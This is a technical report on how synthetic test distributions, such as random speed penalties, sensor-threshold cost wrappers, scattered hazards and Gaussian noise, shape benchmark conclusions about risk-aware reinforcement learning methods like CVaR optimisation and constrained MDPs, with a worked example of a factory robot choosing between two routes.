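# How synthetic test distributions shape conclusions about risk-aware reinforcement learning

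## Risk-aware reinforcement learning and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Risk-aware reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep bad outcomes rare, or at least mild. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving, medical treatment, power grids and portfolio management among the fields where this matters.

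Researchers compare risk-aware methods mostly in simulation, where they decide how danger arises. For instance, they may add random noise to rewards, scatter hazards over a map or make a robot's movements slip occasionally. These choices can change whether a method looks safe and which of two methods ranks higher.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a factory site. At each time step its control program, the agent, observes the situation (the state) and picks an action. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one complete run, in this case a shift of 1,000 steps. Every parcel delivered earns reward, and the return is the sum of rewards over the shift. Cost is counted separately from reward. Each step on which the robot comes too close to a person is a safety violation and adds one unit of cost, and the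 episodic cost is the total for the shift.

The robot can cut through a loading yard or follow a longer footpath around it. The yard is the fast route, and the robot brings in more parcels per shift by using it. The yard is empty on most days but occasionally crowded with people unloading lorries. On the footpath, the careful route, the robot meets pedestrians one at a time, and about as many each day. Return and cost therefore vary from shift to shift even when the policy stays the same, and anyone setting a safety requirement must decide which features of that variation to restrict.

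### A limit on the average

Most work in the field restricts the average. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Write $R$ for the return, $C$ for the episodic cost and $d$ for the budget, the largest cost that the task allows. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

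$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le d .$$

If there are several safety rules, each has its own cost and its own budget. A common method gives the cost $C$ a weight $\lambda$ and maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d)$, where $d$ is the budget. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above budget and lowers it when the average cost is below budget.

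That penalty depends only on the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a small example in which a policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The robot in the yard could easily have such a policy, with nine quiet shifts for every crowded one. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, also object to average limits because many safe runs can offset a few catastrophic ones.

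The gap also appears in trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming measured five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged above that budget in every combination they report. Many of those policies also exceeded the limit on the mean, so they are weak evidence about the difference between the two limits. Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used method, shows the difference more clearly on one of the tasks. Its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25.

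### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures describe the bad end of a distribution directly. Value at risk (VaR) at level $a$ is the smallest cost that no more than a fraction $a$ of episodes exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $a$ is the average cost of the worst fraction $a$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(C)=\frac{1}{a}\int_{1-a}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the cost, so that $F_C^{-1}(0.9)$ marks the point where the worst 10% begins. With 100 test episodes and $a=0.1$, the estimate is simply the mean of the ten costliest. For returns the bad end is the low one, and CVaR averages the lowest fraction $a$ instead.

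In the 90/10 example, the mean cost is 10, CVaR at 0.1 is 100, and VaR at 0.1 is zero. VaR is zero because exactly 10% of episodes have a cost above zero, and it would stay at zero even if each of those episodes had a cost of a million. CVaR reflects how bad the tail is as well as where it starts, which is a large part of its appeal as a safety measure. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at 0.1 is within the budget. A tail-safe policy can still exceed the budget in a single episode, as long as the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is within it.

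Throughout this report, the level $a$ is the share of episodes in the tail, so CVaR at 0.1 covers the worst 10% and CVaR at 1 is the ordinary mean. Some papers, such as *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), instead use a confidence level, where 0.9 corresponds to $a=0.1$.

### The methods under test

One family of methods penalises the spread of returns. A mean-variance agent maximises the expected return minus a multiple of its variance, an approach that *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) traces to Sobel and White. The multiple is the only setting and is easy to understand, which suits manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability. But variance penalises returns above the mean as well as below it, so a shift with unusually many deliveries raises the robot's penalty just as a shift with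 unusually few does.

Exponential utility weights outcomes by how bad they are. Its objective, the entropic risk measure, is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse, since low returns then dominate the expectation. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, note that for small $\beta$ the formula is approximately the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so mild exponential utility and a mild variance penalty nearly coincide. Further from zero they part company, because the exponential takes in every moment of the return distribution, as *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) stresses, and with it any asymmetry and the extremes.

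CVaR policy gradients directly optimize the lower tail of the return distribution. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the basic procedure, which runs a batch of $N$ episodes and updates the policy using only the $aN$ with the worst returns. At $a=0.1$, the algorithm discards nine in ten episodes, including all the successful ones it might have learned from. Each retained episode contributes to the update in proportion to how far its return falls below the estimated quantile, so the update can also vanish if the worst returns are all equal. A simulator that gives every accident the same penalty can cause this, in which case the method's poor performance is partly due to the test.

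CVaR applies to the whole episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "static" risk from "nested" risk, which applies a risk measure afresh at every step and tends to make agents too cautious. Under static CVaR, the best action generally depends on the reward so far. A robot that earned little reward in the morning may have reason to act differently in the afternoon from one in the same place that earned a lot. Many CVaR policy gradient methods ignore that history for simplicity.

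A less direct approach uses a distributional critic. A critic is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from an action. An ordinary critic predicts an average, while a distributional one predicts a whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles, from which the agent can compute CVaR. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) computed it in closed form, without extra sampling. This approach depends on an accurate prediction. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), if a method sets its safety penalty from the critic's own risk estimate, a critic that underestimates the tail early in training leaves the penalty too small. Tetteh and Fleming point out that even an accurate critic estimates a different quantity from the one the final test measures. The critic estimates discounted cost from a given state onwards, with later costs counting for less, whereas the test adds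 up the undiscounted cost of complete episodes.

Constrained methods all limit cost, but they differ in which statistic they limit. Some limit the mean and others CVaR. Some combine a CVaR limit with a distributional critic, so the constrained and distributional families overlap. SteinGate (Chemingui et al.) compares recent episodic costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. The agent pursues reward while the two agree and switches to reducing cost when they diverge. This method does not use a penalty weight on cost.

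### What a test distribution is

To test any of these agents, the experimenter freezes the policy, runs it for a number of episodes and records the return and cost of each. Tetteh and Fleming used 100 episodes per policy and a new random layout of hazards each time. The generator is the rule behind such randomness: which quantities vary by chance, when, with what distribution, and how they depend on the agent's actions. A policy run in a generator yields a test distribution. The probability of a particular episode $\tau$, with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, is

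$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ gives the chances of each starting state and $P$ those of each next state. Both belong to the generator, as does any noise in the rewards or costs. Only $\pi$ belongs to the agent. A tail cost is therefore a property of the pair. The yard policy has no CVaR of its own, only a CVaR in this or that generator.

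Whoever writes a generator determines, on purpose or by default, the shape of the outcome distribution, how outcomes depend on one another, and how the hazard responds to the agent.

Shape covers how large losses get and how often they occur. Muni and colleagues tested their algorithms on a grid where each step costs 1 and each entry into a crater costs 10, so every crater entry is equally severe. Less deliberate choices also affect shape. Chemingui and colleagues observe that termination rules and cost clipping tend to concentrate episodes at zero cost and at the violation threshold. Their own method clips cost at the budget because they consider the size of an overrun secondary. That is a defensible view of safety, but with a budget of 25, clipping makes costs of 26 and 100 identical, which removes a difference that CVaR is meant to capture.

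Dependence concerns whether violations occur alone or in clusters. Wang and colleagues study the CVaR of cost in a single operating period, and they state that this measure does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. Checking a generator only one step at a time misses the same distinction, so a generator can have the right violation rate at every step and still give the wrong distribution of episodic cost.

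It is easy to overlook that hazards can respond to the agent, perhaps because in many simulators they don't. The craters in Muni and colleagues' grid stay where they are, and the simulated robot gets into trouble when its own movements go wrong. Keeping its distance therefore reliably reduces the danger, and the learned policy switched to a longer, safer route as risk aversion grew, at a tail share of about 0.5 to 0.6. People in a loading yard, by contrast, might step aside for a robot or gather round it, and a cautious robot that slows down spends longer among them. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even in a static grid, its risk-averse policies behaved unintuitively when the number of steps per episode was random.

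Researchers often want to know the cautious choice before they run a test. Luo and Delage, like Granados and Pacheco, evaluate their methods on tasks where they can verify risk-averse behaviour. The results are easy to read because an agent either takes the safer option or does not. But that option is known to be safer only under the hazard specified in the test, which may differ from the one the robot will meet.

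### Wrong level, wrong ranking

A mistaken generator can bias a comparison by misstating how risky a policy is (a level error) or by putting two policies in the wrong order (a ranking error). The robot's two routes can show both errors. Suppose the real yard behaves as in the 90/10 example, with 100 violations on one shift in ten and none on the others. On the footpath, each of the 1,000 steps has an independent 1.2% chance of a violation. An experimenter who knows only the yard's average might simulate the yard like the footpath, with an independent 1% chance per step. The binomial distribution then gives the following figures, which are calculated for this constructed example, not measured.

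| Route | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1, independent steps | CVaR at 0.1, crowded days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 10 | about 16 | 100 |
| Footpath | 12 | about 18 | about 18 |

The simulation with independent steps makes a level error, because it puts the yard's tail cost at 16, within the budget of 25, when the true figure is 100. It also makes a ranking error, because the yard beats the footpath on mean cost, tail cost and parcels delivered, although its true tail cost is more than five times the footpath's. Comparing average costs would not uncover the ranking error, since the yard's mean is 10 in both simulations. Training makes matters worse, because an agent that learns to minimise CVaR in the simulation with independent steps will learn to take the yard.

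A simulation ranks the two policies wrongly only if it misestimates their risk levels unequally. If the simulation had halved both tails, the order would not have changed. A generator can therefore be good enough for choosing between methods but useless for deciding whether the chosen method meets its budget.

Published experiments give some idea of how much the generator matters. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in a navigation task while keeping the learning method and its settings fixed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, but CVaR at 0.1 rose from 40.9 to 82.3 and then 176.9. Testing with only one hazard or only eight could therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same method. The size of the effect is uncertain because they did only one training run for each number of hazards, and the result for two hazards broke the pattern.

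In their experiments, two standard algorithms that penalize average cost, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, also ranked differently on different tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had the lower tail cost on a goal-reaching task (297 against 475), while SAC-Lagrangian had a much lower tail cost on a pushing task (76 against 396). These tasks differ in what the robot has to do as well as in their randomness, and SAC-Lagrangian earned almost no return on either, so part of its advantage on the pushing task may come from doing very little. To attribute a reversal to the generator, an experimenter would have to keep the task fixed and change only the randomness.

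## How current benchmarks produce risk

Many of the robot simulations used in reinforcement learning are deterministic, so the same starting position and actions always produce the same run. To test risk-aware agents on them, experimenters have to add risk. The common methods differ in what they randomize, when they randomize it and how much the agent can do to avoid the risk.

### Penalties for running too fast

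HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and its ordinary task is to run forwards. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it a test of risk aversion by adding a random penalty to the reward. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t=\bar r_t-70\cdot\mathbf{1}\{v_t>\bar v\}\cdot B_t ,$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $v_t$ is the robot's forward speed and $\bar v$ is a speed limit. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the robot is above the limit and 0 otherwise. $B_t$ is the only random part. It equals 1 with probability 0.1, and the simulator draws it afresh at every step.

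The penalty stands for the robot breaking, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues describe as rare but catastrophic. The rule fits that description loosely. A real robot that broke would stop or limp, but the simulated one loses 70 points, keeps running at the same speed and may break again on the next step. If it stayed above the limit for all 200 steps of a run, it would break 20 times on average. The agent can avoid the penalty entirely by staying below the limit.

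Two other MuJoCo robots, Walker2D and Hopper, have a limit on torso tilt instead of speed. When the tilt exceeds the limit, Walker2D loses 30 points and Hopper loses 50, again with probability 0.1 per step. If the tilt reaches twice the limit, the robot falls and the episode ends.

The experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed record of earlier runs. Each robot has a "medium" dataset, recorded from a moderately good policy, and an "expert" one. HalfCheetah's speed limit is 4 for the medium data and 10 for the expert data.

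Researchers still use this protocol. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) keeps the penalties for all three robots but halves the probability of HalfCheetah's penalty to 0.05, and it uses datasets that mix policies of different quality. The paper calls the penalties heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly. Strictly, they are not heavy-tailed, since each penalty has a fixed size and an episode can contain no more penalties than steps.

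### When the safest robot also scores highest

Armengol Urpí and colleagues compared their algorithm, O-RAAC, with several alternatives. O-RAAC learns the distribution of returns, optimises a chosen risk measure and stays close to the recorded actions. They trained it for CVaR at 0.1, CVaR at 0.25 and a weighting from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat rare outcomes. The alternatives include BEAR, which is risk-neutral (it maximises the mean return), and a network that only imitates the recorded behaviour. The table gives the winners on each dataset.

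| Data | Highest CVaR at 0.1 | Highest mean return |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | O-RAAC, prospect weighting: CVaR 253, mean 318 | Imitation: CVaR 10, mean 354 |
| Walker2D, medium | O-RAAC, CVaR at 0.1: CVaR 751, mean 1,282 | BEAR: CVaR 517, mean 1,318 |
| Hopper, medium | O-RAAC, CVaR at 0.1: CVaR 1,416, mean 1,482 | BEAR: CVaR 1,252, mean 1,575 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | O-RAAC, CVaR at 0.25: CVaR 695, mean 1,185 | The same |
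| Walker2D, expert | O-RAAC, CVaR at 0.1: CVaR 1,172, mean 2,006 | The same |
| Hopper, expert | O-RAAC, CVaR at 0.1: CVaR 980, mean 1,385 | The same |

On the medium data, the method with the best CVaR never has the best mean return. The trade-off is clearest on HalfCheetah, where O-RAAC's mean return is 36 points lower than the imitator's but its CVaR is 243 points higher. On the expert data, the method with the best mean return is also the safest each time, so these results are poor evidence that an agent needs a risk-averse objective to behave safely.

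HalfCheetah's penalty helps to explain this. It averages $0.1\times70=7$ points per step, and the robot's ordinary reward is roughly its forward speed minus a small deduction for effort. Running at 11 instead of 10 therefore gains about one point per step and loses seven. The robot would have to run faster than about 17 to come out ahead on average, so a risk-neutral agent also has good reason to slow down. Armengol Urpí and colleagues saw a sign of this in their risk-neutral comparison, O-D4PG, which moved towards safe speeds only on HalfCheetah's expert data. They attribute this to the low average return of the recorded behaviour once the penalties apply.

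The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the medium result. A robot running steadily just below 4 would never risk a penalty and would earn close to 800 points in 200 steps, before deductions for effort and for getting up to speed. That is more than twice the mean of any method in the comparison. So in principle, the policy with the best mean is also very safe. The trade-off in the medium data probably reflects what an agent can learn from those recordings more than a real conflict between speed and safety.

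In Walker2D and Hopper, a robot that falls early earns nothing for the rest of the episode, so its return can be low even if it never received a random penalty. On Hopper's expert data, O-RAAC trained for CVaR at 0.1 lasted 494 steps on average and O-D4PG lasted 268. Dividing mean return by mean duration gives about 2.8 points per step for O-RAAC and 2.9 for O-D4PG, so O-RAAC's higher return came entirely from staying up longer. The version of O-RAAC with prospect weighting lasted only 160 steps on the same data. Its mean return was 496 and its CVaR was 488, so luck explains almost none of its low CVaR.

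Duration does not explain every difference. As Armengol Urpí and colleagues point out, BEAR outlasted O-RAAC on Walker2D's expert data but still had a lower mean, and the imitator lasted as long as O-RAAC on Hopper's expert data. HalfCheetah runs always last 200 steps, so falling cannot have affected those results. But on the other two robots, a CVaR score reflects both how well the agent stays upright and how well it avoids random penalties, and only the second depends on the added hazard.

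Fukazawa and colleagues' main comparison has the same feature in a stronger form. Their method, RADAC, has both the best mean and the best CVaR on all six datasets. In a second evaluation, they kept the same penalties but used runs of 1,000 steps instead of 200 or 500, and did not select the best version of each policy from its training history. On four of the six datasets, at least one risk-neutral method then had a better CVaR than RADAC. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, so this is weak evidence that the risk-neutral methods are safer, but it does suggest that the first ranking depended on more than the hazard.

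### One hazard model for training and testing

Fukazawa and colleagues used the same hazard model to add penalties to the recorded rewards before training and to test the methods. The comparison is fair because no method received a signal marking the dangerous steps, so each had to infer the danger from rewards. However, the result only measures how well each method learned this particular hazard, not how well it would perform if the hazard changed.

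There is a theoretical reason to expect some protection from CVaR. For returns, CVaR can be written as a worst-case average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(R)=\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[wR]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le \tfrac1a,\ \ \mathbb{E}[w]=1 .$$

The weight $w$ makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. At $a=0.1$, no outcome may become more than ten times as likely as in training, and CVaR is the lowest mean return that any such change can produce. An agent with a good CVaR therefore has a good mean return under all these changes. Armengol Urpí and colleagues call risk-averse training robust in this sense. They tested it by measuring mean returns when the learned policy moved away from the recorded behaviour, while the penalty rule stayed the same.

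A modest change in the rule can fall outside that guarantee. Suppose HalfCheetah runs above its limit for all 200 steps, with a 0.1 probability of a penalty at each step. CVaR at level 0.1 then corresponds to about 28 penalties per episode. If the probability per step doubled to 0.2, the average would be 40. The weights also cannot introduce an outcome that never occurred in training, such as a penalty of 500.

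Neither the size nor the probability of the penalty matters for a robot that has learned to stay just below the speed limit, but a lower limit could hurt it. A robot that has settled at a speed of 9.5 is safe when the limit is 10, but risks the penalty on every step if the limit drops to 9. An experimenter could measure robustness on this task by freezing the trained policies and then shifting the limit.

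Choosing which policy to test can tighten the fit further. Armengol Urpí and colleagues stopped training at the policy with the best CVaR and reported its results. This is a reasonable way to compare what the algorithms can achieve, but someone deploying a robot in an unfamiliar place could not choose a policy by its CVaR there.

### Cost spikes from a sensor threshold

Another approach leaves the robot's reward alone and puts a wrapper around the simulator, a layer of code that computes a separate safety cost. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, used the cost

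$$c(s,a)=c_a\lVert a\rVert^2+c_b\,\mathbf{1}\{\lVert o(s)\rVert>15\}.$$

The first term is a small penalty for forceful actions. The second adds a spike of 5 or 10, depending on the task, whenever the norm of the observation exceeds 15. The observation $o(s)$ is the list of numbers the agent receives about its situation, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The wrapper adds no randomness. The spike follows whenever the observation is above the threshold, so any variation between test episodes comes from the underlying simulator. The agent can influence the cost through anything that affects its readings, but the threshold has no fixed physical meaning. Robots differ in the number and kind of readings they have, so a value of 15 may correspond to fast movement in one task and to something else in another. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the wrapper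 as a controlled stress test, not a model of a physical hazard.

The paper that introduces BCPPO compares it with six other methods on five tasks, with five training runs for each combination, or 175 runs in all. BCPPO trains five networks to predict cost and discourages actions on which the predictions disagree. No other method had both a higher mean return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO beat a competitor on one measure without losing on the other in 13 of 30 comparisons, and the other 17 were trade-offs. The 95% intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three of the comparisons.

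The wrapper produced the intended gap between average and tail cost. In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy met the budget for mean cost while its CVaR exceeded the same budget. On a task where the robot pushes an object, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost over its five runs was 0.435 per step, within the budget of 0.65, but its CVaR averaged 1.332.

Hou and colleagues measure CVaR at 0.05 from 20 test episodes, and the worst 5% of 20 episodes is a single episode. The 18 policies therefore met the budget on average but exceeded it in at least one of the 20 episodes. Some of the other 157 policies were also unsafe, because they exceeded the budget on average.

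How often the gap can appear also depends on the budget. Ignoring the penalty for actions, a budget of 0.65 with spikes of 10 allows a spike on 6.5% of steps. For Hopper, the budget of about 0.016 with spikes of 5 allows one on 0.3% of steps. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the budget is 3.4 and the spike is 5, so the robot could exceed the threshold on 68% of steps and still comply. Six of the seven methods had an average CVaR below 0.75 on Ant, far below the budget.

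A budget this loose can leave a safety method inactive. BCPPO applies its disagreement penalty only while the weight on cost is positive, which was true in 0.1% of the recorded updates on Ant. For almost all of its training there, BCPPO only maximised reward, so its position in the Ant comparison is very weak evidence about whether penalising disagreement makes a robot safer.

### Hazards scattered over a map

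Three of Hou and colleagues' tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of safety tasks and the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. They replaced its built-in costs with their wrapper, but many other studies keep the built-in costs. In the original version, a small robot drives around a flat arena to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The arena contains hazards, such as circular patches on the floor, and the robot usually incurs one unit of cost for each step it spends in one. It also incurs a cost when it touches some other objects.

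The simulator samples the positions of the robot, the goal and the hazards at the start of each episode. After that, the danger depends mainly on how the robot moves. The robot can detect nearby hazards and, if it steers well enough, avoid most of them. The tail of the cost distribution is therefore due partly to difficult layouts and partly to poor steering.

The risk in Safety-Gymnasium differs from the risk in HalfCheetah. A HalfCheetah agent that exceeds the limit may escape a penalty, and its chance of a penalty on the next step does not depend on whether it escaped one on the last. A Safety-Gymnasium robot that enters a patch incurs a cost at every step until it leaves, and an awkward layout affects the whole episode. Costs on neighbouring steps are therefore linked, even without an explicit rule for clustering. In this respect, Safety-Gymnasium is closer to the loading yard than HalfCheetah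 is.

Its hazards are less like the people in the yard, because the hazards do not react to the robot. Even the moving obstacles in some tasks travel in circles regardless of what the robot does.

The tasks also make it hard to tell caution from competence. A robot that enters fewer patches may have taken longer routes to avoid them, steered better, or hardly moved. For example, on the goal-reaching task, one method that Hou and colleagues tested had the lowest CVaR of all, 0.006, but a mean return of −0.01.

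### Noise in one place and noise everywhere

A simpler design avoids some of these ambiguities. The experimenter marks a region, such as part of a maze or one side of a landing area, and adds zero-mean Gaussian noise, drawn anew at each step, to every reward the agent collects there. Unlike HalfCheetah's penalty, this noise leaves the average return unchanged, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid the region.

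The correct choice is easy to calculate. If the agent spends $k$ steps in the region, the noise at each step is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the return is otherwise fixed at $\mu$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(R)=\mu-1.755\,\sigma\sqrt{k}.$$

Suppose a shortcut saves 10 points but crosses 25 noisy steps with $\sigma=2$. The noise lowers CVaR at 0.1 by about 17.5 points, so a risk-neutral agent should take the shortcut and an agent that maximises CVaR at 0.1 should go around. With $\sigma=1$, the loss is only about 8.8 points, and both agents should take the shortcut. The experimenter's choice of $\sigma$ therefore determines whether the two agents should behave differently.

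Now suppose that the same noise applies everywhere and every episode has the same length. The task looks riskier because returns vary more, but no action reduces the noise. Let $G$ be a policy's return without the noise and $\varepsilon$ the total noise, which is independent of the policy. For a mean-variance agent, the noise subtracts the same amount from every policy's score, since $\mathrm{Var}(G+\varepsilon)=\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$. The entropic risk measure is additive in the same way. The ranking of the policies does not change, so adding the noise does not test how the agent chooses between risks.

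Adding randomness that the agent cannot influence can make a test of risk aversion less sensitive, and can even change the CVaR ranking in favour of the riskier policy. Suppose a careful policy always earns 10, while a bold one earns 12 in 95% of episodes and loses 8 in the other 5%. The bold policy has a higher mean, 11, but its CVaR at 0.1 is only 2, so CVaR clearly favours the careful policy. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100, added to every episode, lowers the careful policy's CVaR to about −165.5 and the bold one's to about −164.7, which puts the bold policy ahead. The noise is so much larger than the bold policy's occasional loss that the difference in means now decides the comparison.

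### Small problems with known answers

In small synthetic tasks, researchers can calculate the right answer before training anything. Fukazawa and colleagues built one in which the agent makes a single decision, picking a point on a plane. Points near the centre earn about 5. Points on a surrounding ring earn about 9, but with probability 0.05 the agent also receives a penalty of 40. Both rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

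The ring has a higher mean than the centre, 7 against 5. Its CVaR at 0.1 is about −11.3, compared with about 4.5 for the centre, because half of the ring's worst tenth consists of penalised choices. The two have equal CVaR at a tail share of about 0.5. An agent that minimises tail risk at 0.1 should therefore choose the centre, and any agent that prefers the ring has failed for reasons unrelated to balance or steering. In Fukazawa and colleagues' experiment, RADAC's choices gathered near the centre. One risk-neutral method moved to the ring, and another made some choices in both places.

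Purpose-built tasks of this kind include the crater grid used by Muni and colleagues and a one-dimensional car task, devised by Armengol Urpí and colleagues, in which speeding risks a fine. All of them offer a dangerous option and a safer one, with numbers chosen so that the dangerous option has the better mean return and the safer one has the better tail. HalfCheetah's penalty shows what can happen when nobody checks the numbers for this trade-off.

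Other small problems test prediction instead of choice. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) studies critics that represent a return distribution by a fixed number $M$ of equally weighted points, called particles. Such a critic can only assign probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$. In the paper's rare-event chain, a catastrophe has a probability of 0.005, and the closest values a critic with 128 particles can assign are zero and about 0.0078. The paper's method also learns a continuous density, and it estimated the probability far more accurately.

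An error like this would be hard to find on a walking robot, where nobody knows the true probability of a disaster. On MuJoCo tasks, Haußmann and Kandemir's method earned about the same return as its competitors, so comparing returns would not have revealed its advantage in predicting rare events. The results also show that predicting a catastrophe more accurately does not guarantee a higher return.

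Exact answers are the main reason to keep simple generators. Simple generators also make failures easier to explain, because the experimenter can change one feature of the hazard and hold the rest fixed. For instance, adding noise to a region changes the spread of returns without changing the mean. Other groups can also reproduce a hazard exactly if it can be defined in one line of mathematics. Hou and colleagues used this to give all seven methods the same cost function, budgets and 20 test seeds, the numbers that fix the simulator's random draws. A detailed simulation of a loading yard would be more realistic, but two laboratories might disagree about its results and be unable to find out why.

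These advantages hold for questions about the algorithm, such as whether it finds the option with the better CVaR or estimates a small probability correctly. How often a robot will hurt someone in a real yard also depends on the yard, so each generator's assumptions about shape, dependence and the hazard's response matter. The table lists those assumptions.

| Generator | Shape of losses | Dependence between losses | Response to the agent |
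|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and tilt penalties | Fixed size, with no more penalties than steps | A new, independent draw on each dangerous step | The agent can avoid every penalty; the limit never moves |
| Sensor-threshold wrapper | A fixed spike plus a small charge for actions | No draw of its own; spikes persist while readings stay high | The agent affects its readings; their link to danger varies by task |
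| Safety-Gymnasium's built-in costs | Usually one unit per step in a hazard | Steps share one layout, and a long stay in a hazard adds up | The agent can steer away; hazards do not react to it |
| Gaussian noise in a region | Symmetric, with extreme values very rare | Usually independent from step to step | The agent can stay out; the region is fixed |
| Gaussian noise everywhere | Symmetric, with extreme values very rare | Usually independent from step to step | None in episodes of fixed length |
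| Ring-and-centre choice | A fixed penalty with probability 0.05 | None, since there is only one decision | The agent chooses whether to take the risk |

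## What Gaussian returns hide

If every policy in a test has Gaussian returns, each policy's CVaR depends only on the mean and standard deviation of its returns. An agent can then choose the policy with the best CVaR without learning the shape of the tail. Some well-known algorithms make the same assumption by predicting a mean and a variance and calculating CVaR from them.

### CVaR as a penalty on spread

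Suppose the return $R$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its $u$-quantile is $\mu+\sigma\Phi^{-1}(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. CVaR at level $a$ averages the quantiles below $a$. With $z_a=\Phi^{-1}(a)$ and $\phi$ for the standard normal density,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(R)=\frac1a\int_0^a\bigl(\mu+\sigma\Phi^{-1}(u)\bigr)du=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{a}\int_{-\infty}^{z_a}z\,\phi(z)\,dz=\mu-k_a\sigma,\qquad k_a=\frac{\phi(z_a)}{a}.$$

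The last step works because the derivative of $\phi(z)$ is $-z\phi(z)$. For costs, the formula becomes $\mu+k_a\sigma$. The factor $k_a$ is 1.755 at a tail share of 0.1, 2.063 at 0.05 and 2.665 at 0.01, so moving from the worst 10% of episodes to the worst 1% increases the weight on the standard deviation by only about half.

Exponential utility also simplifies when the return is Gaussian. In that case $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]=e^{\beta\mu+\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the small-$\beta$ approximation to the entropic risk measure, $\mu+\beta\sigma^2/2$, is exact for every $\beta$.

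CVaR subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, while a mean-variance agent subtracts a multiple of its square, so the two can rank a pair of policies differently. With the right weight, however, they agree on the winner. Let the policy with the best CVaR have mean $\mu_*$ and standard deviation $\sigma_*>0$. Any rival has $\mu-\mu_*\le k_a(\sigma-\sigma_*)$. Since $(\sigma-\sigma_*)^2$ is never negative, $\sigma-\sigma_*\le(\sigma^2-\sigma_*^2)/(2\sigma_*)$. Combining the two gives

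$$\mu-\lambda\sigma^2\le\mu_*-\lambda\sigma_*^2\quad\text{with}\quad\lambda=\frac{k_a}{2\sigma_*}.$$

A mean-variance agent with this $\lambda$ and an entropic agent with $\beta=-k_a/\sigma_*$ also rank the CVaR winner first. A Gaussian test therefore cannot show that a CVaR method achieved something a well-tuned variance penalty could not. A CVaR method may still win such a test if the experimenter chose a poor weight for its competitor, but the shape of the tail would not be the reason.

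In the small lane-choice task in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, a car chooses between a fast lane and a slow one. Both lanes pay Gaussian rewards, with a higher mean and variance in the fast lane. A brute-force search found that the best policy switches from the slow lane to the fast one as the tail share rises. This confirms that the choice depends on the tail share, but an agent that subtracts a varying multiple of the standard deviation from the mean would make the same switch, so the task cannot distinguish the two approaches.

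### Other distributions with the same property

The argument also holds for non-Gaussian returns if every policy's return has the form $R_\pi=\mu_\pi+\sigma_\pi Z$, where $Z$ has the same distribution for all policies. Suppose a risk measure depends only on the distribution of returns, rises by the same amount as the returns when they all rise equally, and scales by the same factor when they are all multiplied by a positive number. Its value is then $\mu_\pi-c_Z\sigma_\pi$, where the constant $c_Z$ depends on the measure and the shape of $Z$ but not on the policy. CVaR satisfies these conditions at every tail share. Among policies with the same mean, all such measures with a positive $c_Z$ prefer the one with the smallest spread.

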